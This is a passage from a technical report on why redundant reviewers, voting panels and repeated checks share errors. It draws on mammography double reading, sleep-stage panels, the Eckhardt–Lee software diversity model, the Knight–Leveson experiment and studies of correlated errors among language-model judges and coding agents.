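Nuala Healy and colleagues studied five years of consensus meetings at a Dublin center. According to AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?*, the readers disagreed on 1.3% of 187,333 screenings, and groups of three to five radiologists referred 40% of the disputed cases and found 108 cancers. Radiology Business' *More proof that US radiologists must abandon the ‘single-reader paradigm’* reports that the meetings missed eight interval cancers, about 7% of the total. The center documented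 interval cancers poorly, so the true share could be higher.

The Norwegian study is larger, and its results are less favorable to consensus. Martiniussen and colleagues covered 487,118 women, about 35,800 of whom had a mammogram that only one of two readers scored as normal. At consensus meetings, readers recalled 8,810 of these women, which led to the detection of 697 cancers, nearly a quarter of all the cancers that screening detected. They dismissed the other 27,008, of whom 340 were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. Those 340 were about a third of the women in the disputed group who turned out to have cancer.

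A third overstates the meetings' mistakes, because some of the 340 cancers were new or appeared away from the flagged spot. Among women whom both readers had cleared, about 0.55% were diagnosed with cancer over the same period. At that rate, about 147 of the 27,008 dismissed women would have been diagnosed anyway. This leaves roughly 190 more cancers than expected, or about a fifth of the disputed cancers if the meetings could have caught all of them. Even this estimate is uncertain, since women with hard-to-read mammograms may have a higher risk of cancer.

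Recalling every woman whom either reader flagged would avoid these dismissals, but Norway would have had to recall 27,008 women on top of the 19,780 it did recall, to find at most 340 cancers earlier. That is about 79 extra recalls for each cancer.

Arbitrators face a harder choice when one of the two readers is a machine. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second human reader with a Google AI system, using mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centers. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated as they would in the clinic. The researchers followed the women for more than three years so they could count cancers that surfaced later.

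| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that either reader flagged | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Cancers still recalled after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Healthy women whom neither reader flagged | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Healthy women not recalled after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

With the AI, the share of cancers that at least one reader flagged rose by almost ten percentage points, but arbitration removed nearly all of the gain. The arbitrators dismissed about 14% of the flagged cancers with two human readers and about 25% with the AI, including 93 that the AI had flagged. The original screening had found only 13 of these 93, and the other 80 were found between screenings or at the next one.

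Some of these decisions were more reasonable than they look. For 84 of the 93 women, the researchers knew where the cancer was, and in 36 of them the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who looked there and saw nothing suspicious had no good reason to recall the woman. In another 44 the AI had marked the right place, but in 20 of those it had also marked at least one wrong place. The arbitrators knew which marks came from the AI, and most said afterwards that they only "somewhat trusted" it. They also correctly overruled 2,307 of the 3,124 AI false alarms that reached them. A second reader that catches different errors is therefore of little use if the adjudicator can't tell its correct flags from its false alarms.

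These studies are better than most. *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus* (Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues, 2017) found 26 relevant papers and concluded that follow-up was too poor to show how well either method works. One study had no follow-up for 58% of the women the arbitrator had dismissed. The review did find that arbitration cut recalls by 18% to 41% compared with recalling everyone either reader flagged. It found no evidence for the common belief that a panel misses fewer cancers than a single arbitrator.

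### What discussion resolves

Panel members can also see one another's arguments and revise their answers. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and Shetty, 2021) tested this on 1,100 chest X-rays. Six radiologists looked for six findings, such as fractures and fluid in the lungs, first alone and then in two panels of three. Each panel settled its disagreements through written discussion online. Both panels judged the same images, so the researchers could check whether a second panel would reach the same result.

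Each panel's majority vote was more consistent than individual readings for all six findings. Discussion further improved agreement on some of them, including fractures and enlarged hearts, and mainly reduced misses. Two rounds resolved most disagreements. This is good evidence that panels are more repeatable than individuals, but the study measured agreement rather than accuracy, and two panels can make the same mistake.

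Sleep recordings gave a less tidy result. Schaekermann and colleagues divided 36 sleep technologists into 12 panels of three. Each panel classified one night's recording in 30-second windows, assigning each window to one of five stages, such as deep sleep or REM sleep. Panel members disagreed on 4,543 of the 10,349 windows, or 44%. Each member then reviewed the disputed windows in turn, saw the others' current answers and reasons, and had to cite a rule from the scoring guidelines. After three rounds, 1,667 windows still had no unanimous answer, which was 37% of the disputed windows and 16% of the whole set.

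The strongest predictor of a lasting dispute was disagreement over what the signal contained. When some members cited slow brain waves, a sign of deep sleep, and others did not, the odds that a window stayed unresolved were more than 150 times higher. Disputes were also more likely to last when members had different amounts of experience or had used different display filters. The filter differences are easy to fix. Members who see differently filtered signals may not really disagree, and showing them the same view could settle the dispute without an expert.

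Discussion also significantly lowered the average share of sleep that panels classified as REM, a measure doctors use to diagnose and monitor several disorders. The shifts ranged from −7.5% to +1.4%. Most of the technologists trusted the revised figures more, but the study can't show whether those figures were more accurate, because sleep stages have no definitive test comparable to a biopsy.

### Items with no settled answer

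A woman either has breast cancer or does not, even if nobody can tell from her mammogram. Sleep stages are different because they exist only as categories in a scoring manual. If the manual's rules are unclear about a window of a sleep recording, there may be no right answer for an expert to find. One technologist told Schaekermann and colleagues that "truly subjective cases" should be recognized as such.

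The error identity assumes that every conflict has a right answer. Suppose that 300 of the 1,800 conflicts in the running example have none. An adjudicator who must say yes or no will in effect choose at random on each, and the final answers will look as certain as the others. If a team later uses those answers to grade a new reviewer, even a perfect one will appear to be wrong on about 150 of the 300, an apparent error rate of 1.5% that no improvement could remove.

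In *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues reviewed 318 medical studies that used expert panels to decide which patients had a disease. Only about 5% of the studies asked the experts how certain they were. In 11%, the experts judged alone and then discussed their conflicts, and in 8%, another expert broke ties. About a fifth did not make clear how the panel reached its decisions, so readers could not tell how conflicts were handled.

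Kellerhuis and colleagues advise against leaving out disputed items because this removes the hardest cases and makes the test under study look too accurate. For example, suppose a test is right on 95% of the items on which reviewers agreed and on 60% of the 18% that they disputed. Its true accuracy is about 89%, but a study that drops the disputed items would report 95%. A better option is to let the adjudicator answer "undecided" or give a probability, and to report those items separately. Adjudicators could overuse this option to avoid hard decisions, so it helps to ask for a reason, such as missing information or an unclear rule, which the team can fix before the next batch.

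### Showing the expert some agreed answers

In *discrepant analysis*, medical laboratories compare a new test with an older one and use a third test to decide between them only when they disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests when no perfect test exists, says that researchers typically advise against this because it gives biased results. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* also gives it as an example of how bias can enter a study.

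The bias arises because the third test's rulings can raise the new test's measured accuracy but never lower it. Each ruling in the new test's favor turns an apparent error into a success, while errors it shares with the older test still count as successes. The same bias appears in the running example if we grade the first reviewer against the final answers. With a perfect adjudicator, the reviewer appears to be wrong on 900 items instead of the true 1,000, because the 100 agreed errors count as right. If the two reviewers shared 500 of their errors instead of 100, each would appear to be wrong on only 5% of items, half the true rate.

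*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* avoids this mistake. It compared a new test for respiratory infections with an established one and ran a third test on the 86 results that conflicted. The third test supported the new one in 55 cases (64%). The study still left all the original results unchanged, on the grounds that a test run only on conflicts could not establish which result was correct.

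Sending agreed answers to the experts as well can reveal errors that reviewers share. Norway already does this for one kind of agreement, because its consensus meetings also discuss women whom both readers flagged. There were about 14,200 of these women, based on figures from Martiniussen and colleagues. The meetings dismissed 3,234 of them, and only 54 of those dismissed were diagnosed with cancer within two years, so both readers had probably raised the same false alarm in most of the dismissed cases.

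Nobody reviews the much larger group of about 437,000 women whom both readers cleared. Of these, 735 later had interval cancers. Martiniussen and colleagues cite studies in which experts who knew the diagnosis could see 20% to 25% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram. At that rate, both readers missed a visible cancer in roughly 150 to 180 of the 735.

Experts can't recheck hundreds of thousands of clean mammograms, but they can check a random sample. In the running example, a sample of 500 of the 8,200 agreed answers would contain about six of the 100 agreed errors. Correcting those six fixes little, but finding them lets the team estimate how many remain. The sampled items should be mixed in with the conflicts, with nothing to mark them as agreed, so that the expert doesn't assume they are right. An expert who errs on 2% of ordinary items would wrongly overturn about ten right answers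 in the sample, which is more than the six or so real errors. A second expert should check every answer the first one overturns before the team counts it as an agreed error.

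## Why reviewers who never confer still make the same mistakes

Most of the calculations so far assume that each reviewer has the same 10% chance of error on every item. In practice some items are harder than others, and this alone makes reviewers' errors overlap more often, even if they never meet. In the running example, uneven difficulty can raise the number of agreed errors from 100 to more than 300 without making any reviewer less accurate.

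### The Eckhardt–Lee model

The standard account of this effect comes from software engineering. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA report, showed that programs written separately do not necessarily fail independently. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make flight-control software safer by having separate teams write the same program and letting the finished programs vote, a plan that assumed independent failures.

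Their model gives each item a *difficulty*, θ, which is the chance that a reviewer drawn at random from a given population gets that item wrong. (In their case the reviewers are programs and the items are inputs.) Nothing links the reviewers' mistakes on any one item, so two of them are both wrong on it with probability θ × θ. Averaging over all the items gives

P(both wrong) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

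E[θ], the average difficulty, equals the single-reviewer error rate p, so the first term is p², the figure for independent errors. Var(θ), the variance, measures how widely difficulty spreads around its average. It can't be negative, so uneven difficulty can only add agreed errors.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 items are hard, with θ = 0.55, and the other 9,000 are easy, with θ = 0.05. (This split differs from the one in the previous section.) Each reviewer is wrong on 550 hard items and 450 easy ones, so the error rate is still 10%. But two reviewers are both wrong on about 302 of the hard items and 23 of the easy ones, or 325 in all.

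| | All items equally hard | Hard and easy items |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers right | 8,100 | 8,325 |
| Conflicts | 1,800 | 1,350 |
| Agreed errors | 100 | 325 |
| Wrong answers among those agreed | 1.2% | 3.8% |

Agreed errors more than triple while conflicts fall by a quarter. A team that tracked only its agreement rate would see it rise from 82% to 86.5% and might mistake this for progress.

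The *error correlation*, ρ, puts the overlap on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). In this model it is Var(θ) divided by p(1−p), which comes to 0.0225/0.09 = 0.25. The number of agreed errors and conflicts then follows from p and ρ alone:

agreed errors = p² + ρp(1−p)

conflicts = 2p(1−p)(1−ρ).

Reviewers can be independent on every single item and still not be independent overall. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that this happens because one reviewer's mistake is evidence about the item. An item has a 10% chance of being hard before anyone reviews it, and a 55% chance if the first reviewer gets it wrong, because 550 of the reviewer's 1,000 mistakes are on hard items. The second reviewer's chance of error is then 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.05, or 32.5%. Someone who already knew which items were hard would learn nothing more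 about the second reviewer's chance of error from the first reviewer's mistake.

The effect can be much larger when errors are rare. Littlewood and colleagues give a contrived example in which all failures occur on the same 1% of inputs. A program picked at random fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but they do so 0.37% of the time, which is 110 times as often.

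Eckhardt and Lee prove that errors are independent only if θ is the same for practically every item; a low θ is not enough. They illustrate this with a population of programs that fail on two inputs in 10,000 on average, where even the hardest inputs cause only one program in ten to fail. Bringing the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five programs according to the independence formula, but seventeen according to their model. Eckhardt and Lee had to make up these difficulties because nobody had measured any, so the example shows only how little variation in difficulty is enough to make the independence formula's forecast wrong.

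The equation describes an average over all the pairs that could be drawn. A particular pair may do better, and two programs whose faults lie in different places will never fail together. The model also assumes that reviewers are perfectly independent on each item, an ideal that Littlewood and colleagues say real projects may not reach. Reviewers who copy one another will share more errors than difficulty alone would produce.

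### What makes an item hard for everyone

"Difficulty" here covers anything that pushes all the reviewers toward the same mistake, including things outside the question itself. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The government prevents them from talking to one another, but they read the same published figures. If those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will be wrong. The advisers may also rely on the same mistaken theory, and weather that gives them all a headache could affect their judgment too.

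The advisers' errors are independent only if we hold all of these common causes fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann credit the political scientist Krishna Ladha with some of the most systematic earlier work on the problem. In papers published between 1992 and 1995, he showed that shared information and other common causes typically make jurors' votes correlated, even when the jurors don't influence each other.

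Difficulty also depends on who the reviewers are. Whether typists misread a smudged 7 may depend on how they grew up writing the digit. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) reports that programs written by people and programs written by language models often fail on different test cases. So an item with a θ of 0.55 for one kind of reviewer might be easy for another.

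### Why later reviewers catch less

In the independent case, each new reviewer misses 10% of the errors that remain. When the set mixes hard and easy items, the first reviewer misses 10% of the items, the second misses 33% of what the first got wrong, the third misses 52% of what is left, and the fourth misses 55%. The fourth reviewer is as accurate as the first but gets a harder mix of items. Hard items make up 10% of the original set, 55% of the first reviewer's errors, 93% of the errors that two reviewers share, and almost all of the errors that reach the fourth.

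After four reviewers, 92 shared errors remain, instead of the one expected if errors were independent. A second pair that rechecks the agreed answers therefore removes 72% of the agreed errors rather than 99%. About 7,460 items pass both layers, and 1.2% of them are wrong. A single layer would achieve that error rate if all items were equally hard, as the simple formula assumes, so the team needs a second layer to reach it.

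From here on, each extra reviewer removes a little under half of the remaining errors. The expected number of errors falls below one only with twelve reviewers, or six layers. By then only about 49% of the items pass, because at least one of the twelve reviewers will have made a mistake on most of the rest.

Most accepted answers to hard items are wrong. All four reviewers agree on about 133 of the 1,000 hard items, and on 92 of those they agree on the wrong answer. The overall error rate among accepted answers is still only 1.2% because the vast majority of them are for easy items.

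### When more votes make the result worse

Hard items are a more serious problem for majority voting, because most reviewers get them wrong. Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on these items, even though it improves accuracy on easy ones.

| Reviewers voting | Errors on easy items | Errors on hard items | All errors | All errors if items were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
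| 1 | 450 | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 65 | 575 | 640 | 280 |
| 5 | 10 | 593 | 604 | 86 |
| 7 | 2 | 608 | 610 | 27 |
| 101 | 0 | about 840 | about 840 | 0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Five reviewers do best. Seven do slightly worse, and an unlimited number do no better than one. Stopping at three is probably sensible, since going from three to five prevents only 36 errors and requires 20,000 more judgments.

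Eckhardt and Lee show that, in general, as the number of voters grows, the error rate approaches the share of items with θ above one half, plus half the share with θ at exactly one half. A low average error rate among voters does not guarantee that this limit is zero. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, each voter has a 99% chance of being right on the easy half of the questions and a 49% chance on the other half. A single voter is right on 74% of the questions on average, but the majority vote of a very large crowd is right on only 50%.

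Yi Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, explains why the error rate can fall before it rises. Because two extra votes matter only where the majority leads by one, enlarging the panel from 2n+1 voters to 2n+3 changes the chance of a wrong majority on an item with difficulty θ by

C(2n+1, n+1) × [θ(1−θ)]ⁿ⁺¹ × (2θ−1),

where C(2n+1, n+1) is the number of ways to choose n+1 voters from 2n+1. The last factor sets the direction, which is down if θ is below one half and up if it is above. The power in the middle sets how long the change continues. For easy items θ(1−θ) is 0.0475, so their improvement is nearly over after five votes. For hard items it is 0.2475, close to the maximum of 0.25, and their decline goes on for hundreds of votes.

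Liu cites two cases from 2024 in which this seems to have happened, both with language models that are now old. As the number of votes increased, voting among GPT-3.5's repeated answers to multiple-choice physics questions became more accurate and then less accurate, and GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy as a judge fell slightly.

Dietrich and Spiekermann also prove that larger groups are at least as accurate as smaller ones if, at every distance from one half, easy items are at least as common as hard ones. For example, there must be at least as many items with θ = 0.45 as with θ = 0.55. Eckhardt and Lee had found that under the same condition, a majority vote among programs does no worse, on average, than a single program. The running example doesn't meet the condition, because it has 1,000 items at 0.55 and none at 0.45. A team can't easily check this condition, because estimating θ for one item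 takes judgments from many reviewers and a known right answer.

Even when the condition holds, a large group can still make mistakes. If θ is above one half for 20% of the questions and below it for the rest, accuracy will level off at 80% as the panel grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann find this more believable than Condorcet's conclusion that a large crowd is infallible.

### Blind spots and error floors

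An *error floor* is the lowest error rate that adding layers of the same kind can reach. Under majority voting, the 1,000 hard items set a floor of 10% for very large panels. Requiring unanimity removes this floor, because a wrong answer then needs every reviewer's vote, and with θ at 0.55 someone will eventually get the item right as the panel grows. But on hard items, unanimous right answers become rare even faster than unanimous wrong ones.

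Unanimity fails only when θ is 1. A *blind spot* is a set of items that every reviewer of a given kind gets wrong, such as the questions affected by a misprint in the official manual. Adding more of these reviewers will never produce a disagreement about such items, so disagreements cannot be used to find them.

With enough reviewers, a small blind spot leaves more shared errors than a large set of hard items. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 items are a blind spot and the other 9,900 are equally hard, with θ at about 0.09 so that the average error rate is still 10%. Two reviewers now share 182 errors, compared with 325 in the example with hard and easy items, and the error correlation is 0.09 instead of 0.25. But four reviewers share 101 errors instead of 92, and six share 100 instead of 28. Further layers can't reduce the total below 100, because every reviewer gets the blind-spot items wrong.

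A team therefore can't use the correlation between two reviewers, ρ, to predict how well a second layer will work. The correlation depends only on the average of θ², while the errors that survive four reviewers depend on the average of θ⁴, which the hardest items dominate. Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how the chance of shared failure varies from input to input. ρ is still the right measure for predicting how one layer of two reviewers will perform.

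### Checks in a series

The same selection of survivors affects checks that only accept or reject an answer. Under the odds rule from the first section, each independent check of the same quality multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor, so failures fall exponentially with each added check. Aksu shows that the number of checks a team needs grows only with the logarithm of the reliability it wants.

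Han replaces one assumption in this argument. Instead of giving every wrong answer the same chance α of slipping past a check, Han lets α vary from one wrong answer to another, just as θ varies from item to item. To keep the mathematics simple, the basic version assumes that checks accept every right answer. Let p₀ be the share of answers that are right before any check. After k checks, the wrong share of the accepted answers is

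(1−p₀)E[αᵏ] / (p₀ + (1−p₀)E[αᵏ]).

If α is the same for every wrong answer, E[αᵏ] is αᵏ. If α varies, E[αᵏ] is larger than the average α raised to the power k, for every k above one, because the wrong answers that pass a check most often contribute most to E[αᵏ]. Han's main example starts with half the answers right, an average α of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3 between two checks' verdicts on the same wrong answer.

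| Number of checks | Wrong share predicted under independence | Wrong share with varying α | Share of remaining wrong answers that the latest check accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 30% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% | 51% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% | 62% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 86% |

After five checks, failures are about twenty times as common as the independence rule predicts, and after ten, about 3,000 times. The two forecasts agree for the first check, so even a careful pilot study of a single check would not reveal the gap.

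Han describes the spread of α with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With this distribution, failures eventually fall in proportion to

k⁻ᵇ,

which is a power of the number of checks instead of an exponential. The exponent b is larger when nearly undetectable errors are scarcer. In Han's example b is about 1.63, so doubling a large number of checks cuts failures to roughly a third. Going from five independent checks to ten would cut them by a factor of about 400. To get the wrong share below 0.1%, a team would need six independent checks or about 65 of the correlated ones.

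A blind spot makes matters worse. If a share B of the wrong answers fools every check, E[αᵏ] can never fall below B, so all the checks together can multiply the odds of a right answer by at most 1/B. If a tenth of the wrong answers fool every check, the limit is a factor of ten, hardly more than the factor of nine that one independent second reviewer contributes in the running example. Under that limit, if half the answers are right to begin with, no number of checks could raise the share of right answers above 91%.

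These numbers are reliable only to the extent that real checks resemble the example. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data. After fitting it to eight simulated verdicts on each of 4,000 wrong answers, Han predicted that 95.4% of accepted answers would be right after five checks, and the true figure was 95.3%. This shows that the fitting method works when α follows a beta distribution, but not that α follows one in practice. As of July 2026, Han knew of no study that had measured the correlation between successive checks on a real system's errors.

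The average α of 0.3 is realistic, though the correlation of 0.3 is Han's choice. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, found that one language model accepted between 12% and 55% of other models' wrong answers to school mathematics problems. They call this rate a blind spot, but in this report's terms it is a false-accept rate, and a second check may still catch some of those answers.

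The power law also holds only if some wrong answers have an α very close to 1. In the example with hard and easy items, where no θ exceeds 0.55, shared errors eventually fall exponentially again, by 45% with each reviewer. Whenever α varies at all, later checks remove a smaller share of the errors than earlier ones. This part of Han's argument doesn't depend on the beta distribution, so it seems safer to rely on.

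### Shared failures that last only one layer

In the models above, whatever makes an item hard carries over from one layer to the next, but some causes of shared error don't. The economists in Dietrich and Spiekermann's example might all be wrong because of the weather or because of misleading bank figures. A second panel that meets a week later will avoid the effects of that day's weather, but it will still read the same figures.

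Liu and colleagues model temporary shared failures. In each panel, with probability ρ, all members cast the same vote, which is as likely to be wrong as a single member's vote. Otherwise they vote independently. The model draws the shared failures afresh when the verdicts move up to the next layer.

With ρ at 0.25, two reviewers in this model share 325 errors, the same number as with hard and easy items, so the first layer's results would look the same in both cases. The results differ once a second pair rechecks the agreed answers. If the second pair's shared errors are independent of the first pair's, the second pair repeats 3.25% of the 325 errors, so about 11 survive. If the same items are hard for both pairs, 92 survive.

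For repeated three-way majority votes, the error rate e changes at each layer to

e → ρe + (1−ρ)(3e² − 2e³).

The first term covers panels whose members all vote the same way, so voting does not reduce errors. The second is the usual formula for three independent votes. With ρ at 0.3, the error rate falls from 10% to 5.0% after one layer and 2.0% after two.

| Layers of three-way votes | Errors, independent votes | Errors, fresh shared failures (ρ = 0.3) | Errors, hard and easy items (ρ = 0.25) |
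|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 280 | 496 | 640 |
| 2 | 23 | 199 | 613 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 68 | 664 |
| Many | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Once e is small, each layer with fresh shared failures multiplies it by about ρ. This is far slower than the squaring that independent votes produce, but Liu and colleagues prove that errors in this model still vanish with enough layers, provided that ρ is below 1, the voters start better than chance and every message arrives intact. The last column has a lower correlation but much worse results, because 1,000 of its items stay hard at every layer. Correlation within each layer isn't enough to keep errors from reaching zero unless some failures also persist across layers.

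This makes it risky to put a measured ρ into the formula. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating ρ by giving several agents the same tasks and correlating their errors. That estimate includes shared errors from both temporary causes and the item itself, but the formula treats all of them as temporary. A team could therefore measure ρ correctly and still expect a third layer to help when it would do harm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation may vary with depth, but they hold it constant to keep the model manageable.

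A team can tell the two kinds of failure apart by giving both pairs some items whose answers it already knows. It would count how often the second pair makes a shared error overall, and how often it does so on the items that the first pair got wrong together. Both rates would be about 3% if the pairs fail independently, but the second rate would be about 28% if some items are harder than others.

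## How much errors overlap in measured panels

Eckhardt and Lee had to make up the difficulties in their example, but measurements on real programs soon followed. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two American universities separately write a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each finished program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, because a common set might have filtered out faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program.

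The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on 702 inputs, or 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 Shape of Code blog post.

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
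|---|---|
| 1 | 15,206 |
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The gap between 127 and 1,255 is 100.5 standard deviations, and a gap of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

Students with different teachers still made the same mistakes. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 71 inputs, and two programs from the University of California failed on all 71. Another Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them.

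About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. In one case, the students had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is either zero or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second possibility. As a result, one program failed on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first failed on all 37 of those. When asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave similar answers, as one would expect from the difficulty model.

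### Objections to the experiment

The experiment drew strong objections, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis and his former students. Avizienis, of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was an early advocate of writing several versions of a program. Around 1990, Knight and Leveson quoted and answered the critics' main points in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

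Some critics blamed the overlap on a casual process, since the programmers were students, followed no prescribed method and faced an acceptance test of only 200 cases. Knight and Leveson reply that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs, whereas programs in one of the UCLA experiments failed on 27%. They concede the comparison may be unfair, because the UCLA researchers may have deliberately chosen difficult inputs. Avizienis also thought that a six-page specification left little room for diversity, and pointed to a later UCLA experiment whose specification ran to 64 pages. Knight and Leveson answer that theirs was short because it didn't explain how to solve the problem. The longer document prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which would tend to make programs more alike.

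The most important objection to the 1986 experiment was that later experiments had found few shared faults. But counting faults that look identical doesn't show how often programs fail on the same input. Some of the shared failures in the 1986 experiment came from faults in quite different parts of the code. Only one of the four other experiments that Knight and Leveson compare with their own tested independence statistically. That experiment, a NASA-led study of 20 programs, also rejected independence.

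This seems to settle the question of independence. A stricter process might still have produced less overlap, but nobody had compared two processes on the same problem.

### Voting helped anyway

Littlewood and colleagues point out that in the 1986 experiment, systems of three programs that voted were on average an order of magnitude more reliable than single programs. People have nonetheless often cited the experiment as a reason not to use several versions of a program.

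According to the table of shared failures, a majority fails on about 37 inputs in a million, averaged over all 2,925 possible trios, compared with 702 for a single program. Voting therefore cut failures by a factor of about 19. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed on about one input in a million, a reduction by a factor of more than 600. Voting was still worthwhile, but the independence formula would have badly underestimated the failure rate.

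These are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues warn that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Larger votes would have done better still. No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed on the same input, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time.

Putting the average overlap between two programs into the formula p² + ρp(1−p) gives an error correlation ρ of only about 0.018. That would hardly matter among reviewers who are wrong 10% of the time, but when errors are rare it can far outweigh the independent term, p². With p at 0.07%, p² comes to about half an input in a million, and ρp(1−p) to about twelve.

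In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). They used the original specification, five agent systems and 23 underlying models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each combination of agent and model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test, and 27 of those then ran on a million inputs without failing. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent.

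Voting helped here as well, but less than it had with the students' programs, because the failures were more concentrated. The average single program failed on 387 inputs and the average trio on 131, about a third as many. The published figures fit a simple model in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. In that model, the 31% of trios that include two or more of these 18 programs fail on all 419 inputs, and the other trios almost never fail.

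Most of this overlap came from one mistake in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

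### The effective number of votes

A common way to express overlap is the *effective number of votes*, the number of independent reviewers who would carry as much information as the actual panel. For k reviewers whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

k / (1 + (k−1)ρ).

The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys, where people from the same area tend to give similar answers. It gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of k correlated votes. If a single vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. The average of k correlated votes has variance v(1+(k−1)ρ)/k, which is larger than v/k because averaging can't remove the variation that the votes share. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula.

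In the example with hard and easy items, where ρ is 0.25, two reviewers are worth 1.6 independent votes, four are worth 2.3 and nine are worth 3. No panel can be worth more than 1/ρ, or four votes.

The effective number of votes is easy to misread because it is based on the variance of an average, not the error rate of a majority. In the same example, it keeps rising as the panel grows, even though majority voting gets worse after five reviewers. Three of the students' programs counted as 2.9 effective votes, but their majority failed more than 30 times as often as it would have if their errors had been independent.

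Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study appeared in May 2026, but the models date from 2024 and 2025. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset, deciding whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

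The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. On 1,000 items from each of two other datasets, they were worth 2.35 and 2.48. All nine were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. They gave the same wrong answer on 29 of those 51. In total they were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. Kohli estimates that unanimous answers from independent models with the same error rates would be right about 99.98% of the time.

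As a consensus layer, the panel cut the error rate from 32% for the average model to 9%, but it left 681 of the 1,000 items undecided. Majority voting barely improved on the best single model on MNLI, with 72.0% correct compared with 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Kohli calculates that a vote of independent models would have been right 94% of the time on MNLI, 22 points above the panel's actual accuracy. Giving more weight to the more accurate models closed less than 1% of this gap. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each model's error pattern without knowing the right answers, closed about 11% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on MNLI. A third method, which weighted models according to the correlations between them, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but made results worse on another,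 so it is hard to recommend.

Using more varied models did not help either. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes, and asking all nine to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94.

Ambiguous items may account for some of the overlap, but probably not most of it. Two thirds of the items came from those on which the annotators had disagreed moderately or strongly, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, and on RewardBench, a test with fixed answers about which of two responses is better, it was worth 1.99.

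Kohli also attributes only 6.8% of the MNLI gap to shared difficulty, but the study measures difficulty by how much people disagree. Items that are easy for people but hard for every language model would make the models fail together, yet this measure counts them as easy. The low figure is therefore not evidence against the difficulty model.

### Better models share more of their mistakes

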